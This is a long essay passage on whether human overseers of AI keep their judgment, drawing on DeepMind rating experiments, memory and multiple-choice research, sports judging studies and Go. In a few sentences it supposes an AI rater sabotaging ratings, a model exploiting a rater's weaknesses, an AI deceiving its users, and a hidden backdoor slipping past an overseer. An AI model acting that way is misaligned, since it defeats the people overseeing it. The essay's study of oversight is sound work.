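The goal is complementarity, which Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) define in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* as a human and an AI together outperforming either one alone. They take it as settled that people and AI will work together, and ask how to organise the work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives two requirements. The human and the AI must make different errors, and there must be some way to exploit the difference. If the human is wrong whenever the AI is, adding the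 human can't help. If the human is sometimes right when the AI is wrong, but nobody can tell when, the human's extra knowledge can't be used.

A person can improve on an AI that is more accurate overall, as a made-up example shows. An AI system checks 1,000 sentences for factual errors. Its confidence is high for 800 of them, and it gets 95 percent of those right (760). Its confidence is low for the other 200, and it gets 60 percent of those right (120), for a total of 880. A human checker who gets 75 percent right on both kinds would total only 750 alone. But if the human checks only the 200 low-confidence sentences, the human gets 150 of them right, and the combined total is 910.

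If the human's skill declines only on the 800 sentences that the AI handles, the total stays at 910, however large the decline. If the human's accuracy on the other 200 falls from 75 to 60 percent, the total drops to 880, which the AI would reach alone. Below 60 percent, the AI would do better without the human.

### How Google DeepMind's researchers divide the work

Researchers at Google DeepMind have applied this idea to the oversight of AI. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described two methods in a short post from December 2024. In hybridization, people and AI systems rate separately, and a rule determines whose rating to use for each item. In rater assistance, an AI helps a person rate, for example by pointing out flaws. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model.

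Their AI checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times for each sentence. The most common verdict becomes its rating, and the share of valid attempts that agree with that verdict becomes its confidence. The researchers accepted the AI's rating if its confidence was above 62 percent and used human ratings for the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or about 15 percent. The humans were more accurate than the AI on those sentences, and the combined ratings were slightly more accurate than the AI's alone, although the researchers had chosen the cutoff using the same sentences.

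The method depends on the AI flagging the sentences it is likely to get wrong, because a sentence it gets wrong with high confidence never reaches a person. The human also sees only difficult cases, which might be excellent practice or might leave them with little sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

Jain and colleagues then gave nine groups of raters different kinds of assistance. Some raters saw only search results, or search results with selected quotations. Others also saw some combination of the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. One group saw an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it wasn't. Raters who saw the verdict along with the reasoning or the confidence tended to accept the AI's mistakes. The most successful assistance showed search results and quotations without a verdict, leaving the judgment to the rater. It helped when the AI was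 right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. This makes sense for sentences the AI is unsure about, because its verdict is often wrong but the pages it found can still be useful.

The opposing cases neither misled nor helped the raters. Jain and colleagues note that these raters had about twice as much text to read as any other group, so many of them may have ignored it.

### What the human still has to contribute

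Jain and colleagues expect AI raters to keep improving, and ask why anyone should keep humans involved. Part of their answer is that AI ability is uneven, so a system that is better than people overall may still do badly on particular problems. Also, a model that has learned to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses may not fool a human with different weaknesses.

Bridgers and colleagues also argue that people have to say what they value, because values change and an AI system probably can't work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. On questions about human preferences, they write, humans are more accurate by definition. A reader of their post objected that people answer the same question differently in different contexts, may disagree with their own answer when asked to reflect on it, and may even prefer an AI's answer. The reader also expected AI to become good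 at predicting how people would respond in new situations. If so, people would still have authority over their own values but would no longer have special knowledge of them.

The other reason is trust. An AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings, and people have much more experience guarding against dishonest humans than dishonest machines. This is a reason to keep people who can judge without relying on the AI, so it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the pair's performance matters.

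Even if AI systems took over all routine rating, Jain and colleagues think people would still have to help train and test them, or write the rules they follow. They also call complementarity a "moving target", because the best division of work between people and AI changes as either improves. Unassisted raters were more accurate in the last round of experiments than in the first. In that last round, the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the unassisted raters' improvement to practice, but people who were good at the task may also have been more likely to return.

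They conclude that human raters will have to get better as AI does, and suggest building assistants that teach. So these supporters of complementarity think oversight still needs human skill in the places where the AI is weak, and those places keep changing. They add that if AI alone consistently beats mixed teams, which they consider the default course, there will be little reason to keep people in most decisions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found only small gains from combining human and AI judgments.

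Another problem is that someone has to know the right answers to tell whether a human and an AI together are getting better. Jain and colleagues got theirs from careful human raters, and expect such answers to become harder to get as AI overtakes experts. An organisation that stopped caring about unaided judgment might lose the people who could tell how well the pair was doing.

### Where the views part

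Whether choosing preserves judgment depends largely on how many comparisons it takes to teach an overseer as much as writing one design from scratch. If comparisons teach almost nothing, no realistic number of them will make up for the lost design work.

A related dispute is whether good judgment requires practice in making things. The operators Bainbridge described learned how a plant behaved by acting on it, while janus claims to select well in styles that janus can hardly write. Beginners could learn a lot from choosing and still miss something that people learn only by making things. The best evidence would come from fields where some judges have done the work they judge and others haven't.

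It is unclear whether people who use AI are losing skill. Someone who accepts help with half of their work still does the other half, and that may be enough to prevent a decline. To see how large any decline is, researchers can look at professional players of games like chess who have trained with engines for years, and at doctors or programmers who suddenly have to work without AI.

How the options are presented might matter as much as whether the overseer chooses among them. Even Mitchell and colleagues would have agents offer several options when the stakes are high. Jain and colleagues got better results by hiding the verdict. Palisse cites early findings that students learn more from evaluating other students' work side by side than one piece at a time, and tested whether mental effort explains the difference. If details like these decide the outcome, some ways of overseeing by choosing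 will preserve judgment and others will erode it.

Finally, a decline in judgment does not necessarily damage oversight. In the example of the 1,000 sentences, the human could forget how to check 800 of them without harming oversight, as long as the AI kept working and was honest about its confidence. If the AI failed or began to deceive its users, the human would have to check those 800 as well.

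## Whether choosing teaches as much as producing

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how much more people remember after producing something than after receiving it. Most of their experiments use single words, which are very different from database designs, but they measure the difference in memory precisely and show when it grows or disappears. Research on multiple-choice exams addresses choosing, which falls somewhere between producing and receiving.

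### The word-pair experiments

*The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) tested whether the old belief in learning by doing held for something as simple as remembering a word. People who can produce any word may pick ones that are easy to remember, so the experiment led everyone to the same words. Students got a rule, such as "synonym", and a stack of cards that each showed one word and the first letter of another. Given "rapid" and the letter f, they produced "fast". Students in the reading condition saw "rapid" and "fast" printed together. Everyone said both words aloud.

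In the first experiment, 24 students went through 100 cards and then tried to pick out the words they had already seen or produced from sets of three. Those who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident when they were right. This held for synonyms, opposites, rhymes and two other kinds of pair. Whether students had four seconds per card or set their own pace made no reliable difference.

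In the last of the five experiments, students saw 66 rhyming pairs five times, producing the second word in half of them and reading it in the other half. When tested with the first word of each pair, they recalled 68 percent of the words they had produced and 61 percent of the words they had read, an advantage of about two words in 33.

The benefit may also be narrow. A student has to read "save" with some care to produce "cave" from it, yet in a recognition test students remembered the first words no better when they had produced the second. A later recall test left this less clear. If the recognition result also holds for larger pieces of work, an overseer who writes a design will remember the design better, but not necessarily the requirements it had to meet.

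### When the advantage grows or disappears

Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues pooled 86 studies in 2007 and found that producing had an average advantage over reading of 0.40 standard deviations, enough to move an average reader ahead of about two thirds of the other readers. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020), a larger meta-analysis, covered 310 experiments and found that people remembered an average of 58.1 percent of what they had produced and 47.8 percent of what they had read. Small studies tended to find bigger differences, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished, but the estimated difference is still 8 percentage points after correcting for this.

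The average hides a lot of variation, as these figures from McCurdy and colleagues show:

| Kind of experiment | Remembered after reading (%) | Remembered after producing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same people read and produce | 45.6 | 60.0 |
| Different people read and produce | 50.0 | 57.3 |
| Test straight away | 47.9 | 57.9 |
| Test after more than a day | 44.4 | 60.8 |
| Words | 47.1 | 60.3 |
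| Numbers | 39.2 | 60.0 |
| Made-up words | 43.9 | 44.3 |

The advantage is twice as large when the same people do both tasks as when separate groups do one each. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) had already warned that having the same people do both inflates the advantage, because they may pay more attention to the items they produce, and recalling those items can interfere with recalling the rest. An overseer who only chooses doesn't switch between tasks, so the 7-point difference between separate groups is the better guide. That figure may be too low, however, because overseers need their skill for months, and the advantage was about 16 points when the test came more than a day later, although only about 40 of the 804 comparisons used a delay that long.

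These experiments normally give both groups the same number of words, so readers can't use the time they save to read more. On average, someone who produces 100 words remembers about 58 of them. The averages suggest that a reader would need about 122 words to remember as many, assuming that the percentage held up on a longer list. If the test came more than a day later, the reader would need about 137 to match someone who had produced 100. By comparison, the made-up learner in the earlier example of skill loss needed ten assisted tasks to match one unaided task. Word-list results can't establish how the two compare for judgment, but they don't support the idea that producing teaches many times as much as receiving.

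How much the producer has to supply also seems to matter. McCurdy and colleagues sorted the tasks by how tightly they constrained the answer. In the loosest tasks, people saw only a word such as "open" and came up with another. In the tightest, they also got a rule and the first letters of the answer. People remembered 64.2 percent of the words from the loosest tasks and 52.8 percent from the tightest. An overseer who picks one of five finished designs supplies even less than someone completing "cl" to make "close", so choosing may teach even less. But the comparison is between different studies, and the difference appeared only when people had to recall the words. The level of constraint made no reliable difference when they only had to recognise the words, which is closer to an overseer's work.

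### Why producing helps

McCurdy and colleagues found that producing had an advantage of about 17 points on both hard and easy tasks. If effort explained the advantage, hard tasks should have helped more. The studies had no common measure of effort, so this doesn't rule the explanation out, but it counts against making overseers' work harder for its own sake.

Another explanation for the advantage of producing is that people neglect the items they read when they also have others to produce. If neglect were the whole explanation, the advantage should vanish when separate groups do the two tasks. It shrinks by half, so neglect explains only part of it.

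A third possibility is that producing an answer activates what a person already knows about its meaning. This fits the results for made-up words, which have no meaning and show no advantage. If it is right, beginners would benefit less from producing answers, because they know little that could be activated. But *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* found an advantage even for made-up words when people learned them as names for ordinary things. McCurdy and colleagues also cite classroom research in which students learned new material better by attempting an answer than by reading it, even when the attempt was wrong, as long as someone then corrected them.

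McCurdy and colleagues find the most support for Hirshman and Bjork's explanation that producing a word has two effects. It makes the word more distinctive, which helps in recognition tests, and it strengthens the link between the word and its cue, which helps when people have to recall the word from that cue. Producing helps in both kinds of test.

This explanation reflects a more general principle that people remember best when a test calls for the same kind of thinking as the original task. For example, people remember a word's colour or typeface slightly better after reading it than after producing it, because reading involves looking at the letters. Overseers' daily work is choosing, so the principle suggests that practice at choosing might prepare them better than practice at writing, an idea that research on exams can test.

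### Multiple choice as practice

Answering questions about material usually helps people remember it more than rereading it does. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) note that this testing effect closely resembles the generation effect on the surface. Students have to produce the answer to a short-answer question but only pick out the answer to a multiple-choice question, so comparing the two as forms of practice comes close to comparing producing with choosing.

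Reviews of this research disagree. Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, found that practice at recalling answers helped more than practice at recognising them. Adesope, Trevisan and Sundararajan (2017), in *Rethinking the Use of Tests*, pooled 118 studies and found a larger benefit from multiple-choice practice than from other formats. According to a summary for teachers by TIE, an organisation that serves international schools, Adesope and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into this because it contradicts a growing body of research in which more effortful recall leads to better memory. Sparks (2017), in *Study Skills*, reports that practice tests mixing several formats worked better than either short-answer questions or recall from cues.

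One reason for the disagreement may be whether students find out the right answers. In *Test format and corrective feedback modify the effect of testing*, Kang, McDermott and Roediger (2007) had 48 students read four short psychology papers. Students answered multiple-choice questions after one paper, answered short-answer questions on the same kind of facts after another, and reread the facts after a third. Three days later they took a test with both kinds of question. Multiple-choice practice had helped more than short-answer practice, but not reliably more than rereading. In a second experiment, students saw the correct answer after each practice question, and short-answer practice helped most.

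A student who can't produce an answer and is never told it gains little from the attempt, whereas a multiple-choice question at least shows the right answer among its options. Multiple choice loses this advantage once students get feedback. The final test contained both formats, so the result also counts against the idea that practice with multiple-choice questions is the best preparation for answering them.

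Smith and Karpicke (2014) ran four experiments with 372 students and tested them a week later, including on questions that required an inference from the text. Some students practiced by trying to recall each answer before picking it from a list, much as Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers record their own decision before seeing the agent's. Neither this nor short-answer practice did much better than multiple choice alone until the fourth experiment, in which students recalled the answers more often during practice.

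### What people learn from the options they reject

Choosing has an advantage over producing because it can make people think about the alternatives. Little and colleagues (2012), in *Multiple-Choice Tests Exonerated, at Least of Some Charges*, had 32 students read about Yellowstone Park and the planet Saturn, then answer practice questions on one of the two. One question asked for the oldest geyser in the park, with four real geysers as options. The correct answer is Castle Geyser. A student who considers Steamboat Geyser may reject it after remembering that it is the tallest. That fact answers a different question, which the student would see only on the final test.

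In the final test, students had to produce every answer themselves. Those who had practised with multiple choice did better on the repeated questions than those who had practised producing answers, perhaps because they had got 70 percent right during practice, compared with 43 percent for the other group. On the related questions, practice at producing answers made students do worse than on material they hadn't practised, since recalling one fact can make related facts harder to recall. Multiple-choice practice did not cause this harm. In a second experiment with 96 students, it reliably improved their answers to the related questions, whether or not they had received feedback. Feedback did remove the advantage of multiple choice on the repeated questions.

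This worked only when the wrong options were plausible. In an earlier experiment, Little and Bjork asked students which outer planet astronomers discovered through mathematical predictions (Neptune). Students later remembered more about Uranus and Saturn if those had been the wrong options, but they gained nothing from Mercury and Mars, which they could dismiss as inner planets. An overseer who compares one good design with four obviously bad ones would probably learn as little. Good designs that fail for different reasons would be better practice, but an overseer is also most likely to misjudge them.

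Misjudging the options does lasting harm. *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing* (Roediger and Marsh, 2005) found that multiple-choice practice improved later answers overall, but that students also repeated some of the wrong options on the final test, even though the instructions warned them not to guess. The more wrong options they had read, the more often they did this and the less the practice helped. *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests* (Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues) found that both the benefit and the harm were smaller after a week but still present.

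Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) conclude that errors from multiple-choice practice persist because students reasoned their way to them, not just because they saw the wrong answer, and that the benefits of the practice still outweigh these errors. Butler, Marsh and colleagues, in *When additional multiple-choice lures aid versus hinder later memory*, found that extra wrong options helped people remember lists of unrelated words but hindered memory for facts from prose. In *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008), students who were told the correct answers, either at once or after a delay, later repeated fewer of the wrong ones.

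An overseer is in a worse position to learn than these students. A teacher writes a question with one right answer and can reveal it afterwards, but an overseer may have no sound option to choose and may never get feedback. The students had also just read the material, so the options prompted them to recall it, while a beginner choosing among database designs may have nothing to recall.

### When beginners learn more from finished solutions

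There is good evidence that beginners can learn better by studying solutions than by producing them. Sweller and Cooper (1985) had one group of algebra students solve a series of problems. Another group solved fewer problems and studied worked examples, which are problems with their solutions written out step by step. The students with the examples spent much less time learning and afterwards solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. Researchers have since found this worked-example effect in many other subjects.

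The usual explanation is that beginners use up their working memory searching for a solution. They compare where they are with where they need to be, try a step and check whether it helped, which leaves little attention for noticing why certain steps belong together. A worked example removes the search. Its benefit seems to contradict the generation effect, in which people do better when nobody supplies the answer.

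Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015) reconciled the two by looking at how many parts of a task a learner has to keep in mind at once. Someone memorising 100 pairs of synonyms can learn "rapid" and "fast" while ignoring the other 99, but someone solving an equation can't change one side without considering the other. In their first experiment, students learned more from worked examples when the material had many interacting parts, and more from producing answers when it had few. In their second experiment, the students had more expertise, and producing answers was better for both kinds of material. People who know a subject well treat several parts as a single familiar unit, so a task that overwhelms a beginner is simple for them.

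The better way to learn can also change as the same people gain skill, which researchers call expertise reversal. Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues reported in 2001 that trade apprentices at first learned more from worked examples, but with training the examples became redundant and they learned more by solving problems.

A database design has many interacting parts, so based on these results, a novice overseer could learn more from studying good AI designs than from struggling to write one. But this depends on the designs being correct and explained, as worked examples are. An AI proposal might be neither, and a beginner who has to find its flaws is solving a hard problem again. Beginners would probably learn best by studying sound designs with the reasoning shown, then writing more and more of their own. Trials that give learners AI help and then remove it can test whether beginners do gain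 from finished answers.

The prediction is less favourable to choosing when the overseer is an expert. Experts gain little from being shown a solution and learn more by producing one, an effect called expertise reversal. But they are also best placed to benefit from plausible alternatives, because they know enough to recall why one fails. Expertise reversal also concerns learning something new, while an expert who moves into oversight mostly needs to keep the skills they have. They might learn almost nothing from a day of choosing and still do enough thinking to stay in practice.

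### Forgetting whose idea it was

Choosing among an AI's ideas might also make people lose track of what they contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each person listed five ideas of one to three words for each of eight problems, using a chatbot for half of the problems. They then wrote a sentence about every idea, again using a chatbot for half of them. So people used the chatbot at both steps for some ideas, at only one step for others, and not at all for the rest.

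About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences along with 20 they had never worked on. For each one, they said whether they remembered it and whether the idea and the sentence had come from them alone or from work with the chatbot. They were best at this when they had done everything themselves. The odds of correctly naming the source of the idea were 95 percent lower than in that case when the chatbot supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86 percent lower when the person had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence.

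Those figures are cuts in the odds of a correct answer, so accuracy falls by less than they suggest. If someone names the source correctly 95 times out of 100 after working alone, their odds are 19 to 1. Mixed work that cuts those odds by 95 percent would leave 0.95 to 1, or about 49 correct answers in 100, which is about as good as a coin toss. A cut of 86 percent would leave about 73. Using the chatbot for both steps made up for part of the loss, perhaps because people who use AI throughout have less to tell apart.

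People also overestimated how well they had done, by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences. Some confusion of this kind is normal even without AI. Slamecka and Graf asked students whether they had produced or read each word they recognised, and the students were right 74 percent of the time, even though they were tested in the same session.

Someone who forgets where a design came from can still see that it is bad, so the experiment doesn't show any loss of judgment. It does suggest one way a loss could go unnoticed. To assess their own judgment, overseers have to remember which decisions were theirs. They will overestimate their skill if they credit themselves with some of the AI's good ideas, and underestimate it if they take the blame for its mistakes. A written record of who proposed what would be more reliable than memory.

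### From remembering to judging

These experiments measured almost nothing but memory and problem-solving ability. An unaided test of judgment requires people to rank new options by quality. Memory probably helps with that, since a programmer who remembers how one design failed may recognise the same weakness in another. But a programmer could remember every design they ever saw and still give too much weight to neatness and too little to what happens when two users save a change at the same time.

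Learning also doesn't always carry over to new cases. The algebra students in Sweller and Cooper's experiments improved only on problems with the same structure as those they had studied. Smith and Karpicke's inference questions are closer to judgment, since students had to go beyond what the text said, but each question still had a correct answer that followed from the text. Any conclusion about overseers from this research is therefore an extrapolation.

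## Whether good judges need practice in making things

Memory experiments can't settle whether overseers need practice at making things. A more direct test compares how well people who make something and people who only assess it judge the same examples. Researchers have run such tests with circus acts, free throws and football tackles, among other things.

### Picking successful circus acts

Circus performers create acts and managers decide which ones go into a show, much as an overseer picks from an AI system's proposals. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, had 339 circus professionals forecast how audiences would receive new acts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who’s the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, 177 of them were creators, 120 were managers and 42 did both jobs. Berg also asked 150 people from outside the circus to make forecasts.

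Each person watched ten videos and estimated what percentage of the public would like each act, share it and go to see it. To find out how well the acts did, Berg had 13,248 members of the public watch one video each. They rated it, and they could share it and give the performers part of a small cash bonus.

Creators forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers did. Managers did no better than outsiders overall, and INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* reports that they did worse on one measure. People who did both jobs scored between the creators and the managers. The creators' advantage came from forecasting unusual acts, which included some of the biggest hits. Managers tended to undervalue these acts and prefer conventional ones.

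Most of the managers had once been creators, as Lee (2016) notes in an article for Stanford's business school. If creating circus acts gave people a lasting ability to judge them, the managers should have done better than the outsiders. Perhaps they lost the ability after they changed jobs, which would support the case for erosion. But nobody had tested them while they were creators, and circuses may promote people whose taste was always conventional.

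Creators judged their own acts poorly, expecting them to do better than they did, probably because of overconfidence. An INSEAD Knowledge article by the editor of the journal that published the study reports that creators with a record of success judged especially badly. Berg found that creators lost their advantage over managers when their own poor ideas had succeeded anyway.

Something similar happens in basketball. For *Influence of skill level on predicting the success of one's own basketball free throws*, Maglott, Chiasson and Shull (2019) had 40 college and recreational players shoot free throws while wearing glasses that blocked their view as soon as the ball left their hands. The college players were better than the recreational players at recognising their successful shots, but worse than chance at recognising their misses. An overseer has less reason to overrate an AI's designs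 than their own, which is a point in favour of separating making from judging.

Berg also ran a laboratory experiment, because people who choose to be performers may differ from people who choose to be managers. He randomly assigned participants to think up new products or to describe criteria for evaluating them. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that he had already tested on consumers. Those who had thought up products were more likely to put the best idea first. Berg attributes this to divergent thinking, the search for many possibilities before narrowing them down, which he says is part of producing ideas and keeps people open to unfamiliar ways an idea might succeed.

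The best of the four ideas was also highly novel, so the test favored people who were open to novelty. That openness might make people do worse if the novel ideas were the bad ones, and an overseer has to reject many novel ideas that seem plausible. The two groups may also have differed because writing criteria hurt people's judgment, rather than because inventing products helped it.

The effect appeared within a single experiment, which is too short for anyone to gain or lose much skill, so at least part of the managers' trouble may have come from how they approached the task. If so, an overseer might get some of the creators' advantage, without spending years as a designer, by sketching a few designs before looking at the AI's.

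### Predicting free throws from cut video

Whether a basketball shot goes in is not a matter of taste, as a circus act's success with the public partly is. Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, showed people 12 films of free throws, half of them successful, and stopped each film at ten different points. Viewers answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The viewers were ten players from the Italian professional league, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. The expert watchers saw about as much basketball each week as the players did.

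| Group | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) | Right when they gave an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7 | 3.8 | 29.5 | 95 |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8 | 16.9 | 39.3 | 72 |
| Novices | 40.4 | 10.2 | 49.4 | 80 |

The last two columns are derived from the others. Years of watching had not made the coaches and journalists reliably better than novices. They may have been more willing to commit to an answer without being more accurate, although their higher error rate could be due to chance. Novices also tended to wait until they could see the ball in flight, which made their answers easier to get right.

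The players' lead was greatest while the ball was still in the shooter's hands, so they must have been reading the shooter's body. In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues stimulated the part of viewers' brains that controls movement and measured how strongly a hand muscle responded. When the ball left the shooter's hand, the players' muscle responded more strongly to misses than to successful shots. The other groups showed no such difference. Aglioti and colleagues concluded that "seeing without doing is not enough to achieve excellence".

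However, the coaches were former players who had stopped playing an average of 9.4 years earlier, so they resemble the circus managers who used to be performers. Five coaches are too few to show whether former players keep any of their advantage. People who are already good at reading movement may also be more likely to become professionals, in which case playing isn't the only reason they see more.

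Later studies agree only in part. In *The effects of sport expertise and shot results on basketball players' action anticipation*, Li and Feng (2020) tested 88 men and let them answer only "in" or "out". College players did no better than non-athletes until the ball was falling towards the basket, when they got 71 percent right and the non-athletes 59 percent. Li and Feng suggest that the "I don't know" option exaggerated the early difference in the older study, because cautious novices used it more. That can't fully explain the difference, since the professionals in that study gave more answers and still made fewer mistakes. But Li and Feng's players weren't professionals, and they saw only six still pictures per second, which may have hidden small movements of the hand.

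Li and Feng did not test a group of expert watchers. Rugby allows a better comparison of doing with watching, because everyone on a team sees many place kicks but only one or two players take them. In *Kicking in or kicking out*, Paolini, Bazzini and colleagues (2023) asked 35 kickers, 26 rugby players from other positions and 64 people who didn't play to predict the outcome of kicks from videos that ended a fifth of a second after the foot met the ball. The kickers did better than the non-players, and the other rugby players fell in between without differing reliably from either group. When the video showed the kick from behind, the kickers did better than both groups. Among the rugby players, those who had taken more kicks predicted these kicks better, while the number of matches they had watched made no detectable difference.

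Still, the kickers' overall score was equivalent to about 54 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Performing a movement seems to help people predict it, but the size of the benefit varies greatly between studies. Overseers also have time to read a plan and don't have to interpret anyone's posture, so whatever players gain from physical experience may not apply to overseeing.

### Referees and gymnastics judges

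Many sports officials used to compete. *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* (Pizzera, 2015) reviews the research on whether this helps them judge. In one study, people watched soccer clips and decided whether a falling player had been fouled or had dived. Referees and skilled players were the most accurate. Fans who used wheelchairs, and who knew the game from watching it, did no better than novices. In another study, pole vaulters with no practice at judging spotted rule violations about as accurately as pole-vaulting judges, and both groups were more accurate than spectators.

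Pizzera's own study is narrower, because it compared only trained gymnastics judges. Those who could perform the skill they were scoring were more accurate than those who couldn't. This ability accounted for 26 percent of the variation in their accuracy, and adding their years of judging or watching didn't improve the prediction. But the advantage may be limited to certain skills. When 35 judges scored gymnasts on the vault, those who could perform the skill were no more accurate than the rest, but judges with a higher licence did better than those with a lower one.

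Comparisons like these can't rule out that the better judges were better athletes to begin with, but experiments that train people can. In one that Pizzera cites, people who learned unfamiliar arm and leg movements while blindfolded became better at telling those movements apart by eye. Practicing a movement can therefore improve people's perception of it without any extra watching.

The evidence from a task closer to refereeing is less clear. Over six weeks, one group of footballers practised faking fouls, a second group watched them and a third did neither. The practice group was no better at judging fouls immediately afterwards, but was more accurate in a later test. Pizzera describes this as a long-run benefit in one place in the review and as no improvement in another.

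Other research suggests that people can learn to judge mainly by judging. Pizzera and Raab (2012) compared the histories of 370 officials in four sports. Years of officiating best predicted performance in handball, ice hockey and trampoline, while years spent watching best predicted it in football. Time as an athlete also predicted performance in ice hockey and trampoline, but not in the other two sports. The performance scores came from written exams and observers' reports, which may measure knowledge of the rules more than the ability to see what happened.

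Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making*, tested 49 judges of aerobic gymnastics. The 23 with international licences had judged for an average of 14.5 years, and the other 26 for two. The experienced judges scored both the difficulty and the execution of moves more accurately. They were also 14 years older on average and had qualified at a higher level, so practice may not fully explain the difference. Pizzera describes more direct support from training programmes in which referees practised on video clips and their decisions became more accurate.

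### Experts who judge things they can't make

Outside sport, many skilled judges don't produce what they judge. Astronomers, for example, can't make stars. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. They couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found that some of the signs they had been using were missing from the medical literature.

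The example of the nurses comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein had spent his career studying experts with good intuition. They set out to find where they disagreed about when to trust professional intuition, and found that they mostly agreed.

In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether their experienced members showed real expertise. Livestock judges, grain inspectors, soil judges and photo interpreters did, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and court judges performed poorly. Practice in making things doesn't explain this division, since a grain inspector needn't have grown grain and an admissions officer has at least been a student.

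Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for expert judgment. The first is a regular environment, with stable links between what the judge can observe and what happens next. A burning building probably shows some signs before it collapses. There are few signs that a share price will rise, because if public information could predict the rise, the price would already have risen. The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn those links, through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that expertise requires a predictable task and immediate, accurate feedback.

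Confidence doesn't make up for the lack of either condition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Good judges may also be skilled at only part of their job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, can be good at assessing unpaid bills and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Neither they nor the people who rely on them can easily tell where the skill ends.

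These conditions suggest that making things might help people judge them partly because making often comes with feedback. A programmer who writes a faulty database query may get an error message within seconds, and a player sees where every shot lands. If feedback is the main benefit, people who get equally good feedback on their judgments wouldn't need to make things themselves. This would fit the grain inspectors, but not the football fans, who had seen many referees' decisions and replays and still couldn't tell a foul from a dive. Probably some tasks, but not all, depend on knowledge that people get only from doing.

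### What overseers find out about their choices

An overseer who checks code against a reliable set of tests is in a position fairly similar to the grain inspector's, because the environment is regular and feedback comes quickly. An overseer who picks a business strategy is closer to the experts on world politics whom Kahneman and Klein discuss, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Database design falls in between. Its principles are stable, but a bad layout may work well for a year and fail only when the company has ten times as many customers, by which time the overseer may have forgotten choosing it.

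The circus manager is probably the closest match to the human overseer. Managers see how audiences respond to the acts they book but not to most of the acts they turn down, and overseers likewise don't see how most of the proposals they reject would have turned out. In games, by contrast, players learn within hours whether they have won or lost.

Feedback on accepted proposals also becomes less informative as the AI improves. If 50 of an AI's 100 designs are sound, an overseer who approves everything sees half of them succeed. A skilled overseer who catches 40 of the 50 bad designs and wrongly rejects one good one approves 59, of which 49 succeed, an obviously better rate of 83 percent. If 95 of the 100 designs are sound, approving everything gives a success rate of 95 percent. An overseer who catches four of the five bad designs and wrongly rejects two good ones approves 94, of which 93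 succeed, or 99 percent. Over a few dozen designs, the careless overseer and the skilled one would then have nearly the same record.

A capable AI could therefore give its overseer a long run of successes that the overseer did little to earn. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by luck come to believe they have skill, and the creators in Berg's study judged worse after their poor ideas had done well. No one has tested whether the same happens to people who approve an AI's good ideas, but the conditions for it exist.

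Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. An overseer's chosen plan can succeed for a similar reason if it gets the company's best staff and most of its money. Its success is then weak evidence that it was the best plan on the list.

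Organisations could improve the feedback by building some of the rejected designs or having independent experts grade them. Planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, also gives the overseer quick and definite feedback. Deliberate deception is harder to practise detecting, because an overseer who approves a well-hidden backdoor may never find out, like an auditor who misses a well-hidden fraud. Planted faults can train overseers only on the kinds of deception that somebody has already thought of.

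## What happened to professional Go players after AI surpassed them

Professional Go players get the quick, definite feedback that most overseers lack. Tournament rules forbid using AI during play, so each game also tests their unaided judgment. But players must find good moves themselves, which is harder than ranking someone else's short list.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and the player who surrounds more territory wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. From 2017 anyone could download a program stronger than any professional, and professionals have studied with such programs ever since. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that no human has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference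 between two players' ratings, while a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 should win about one game in 1,600 against that version.

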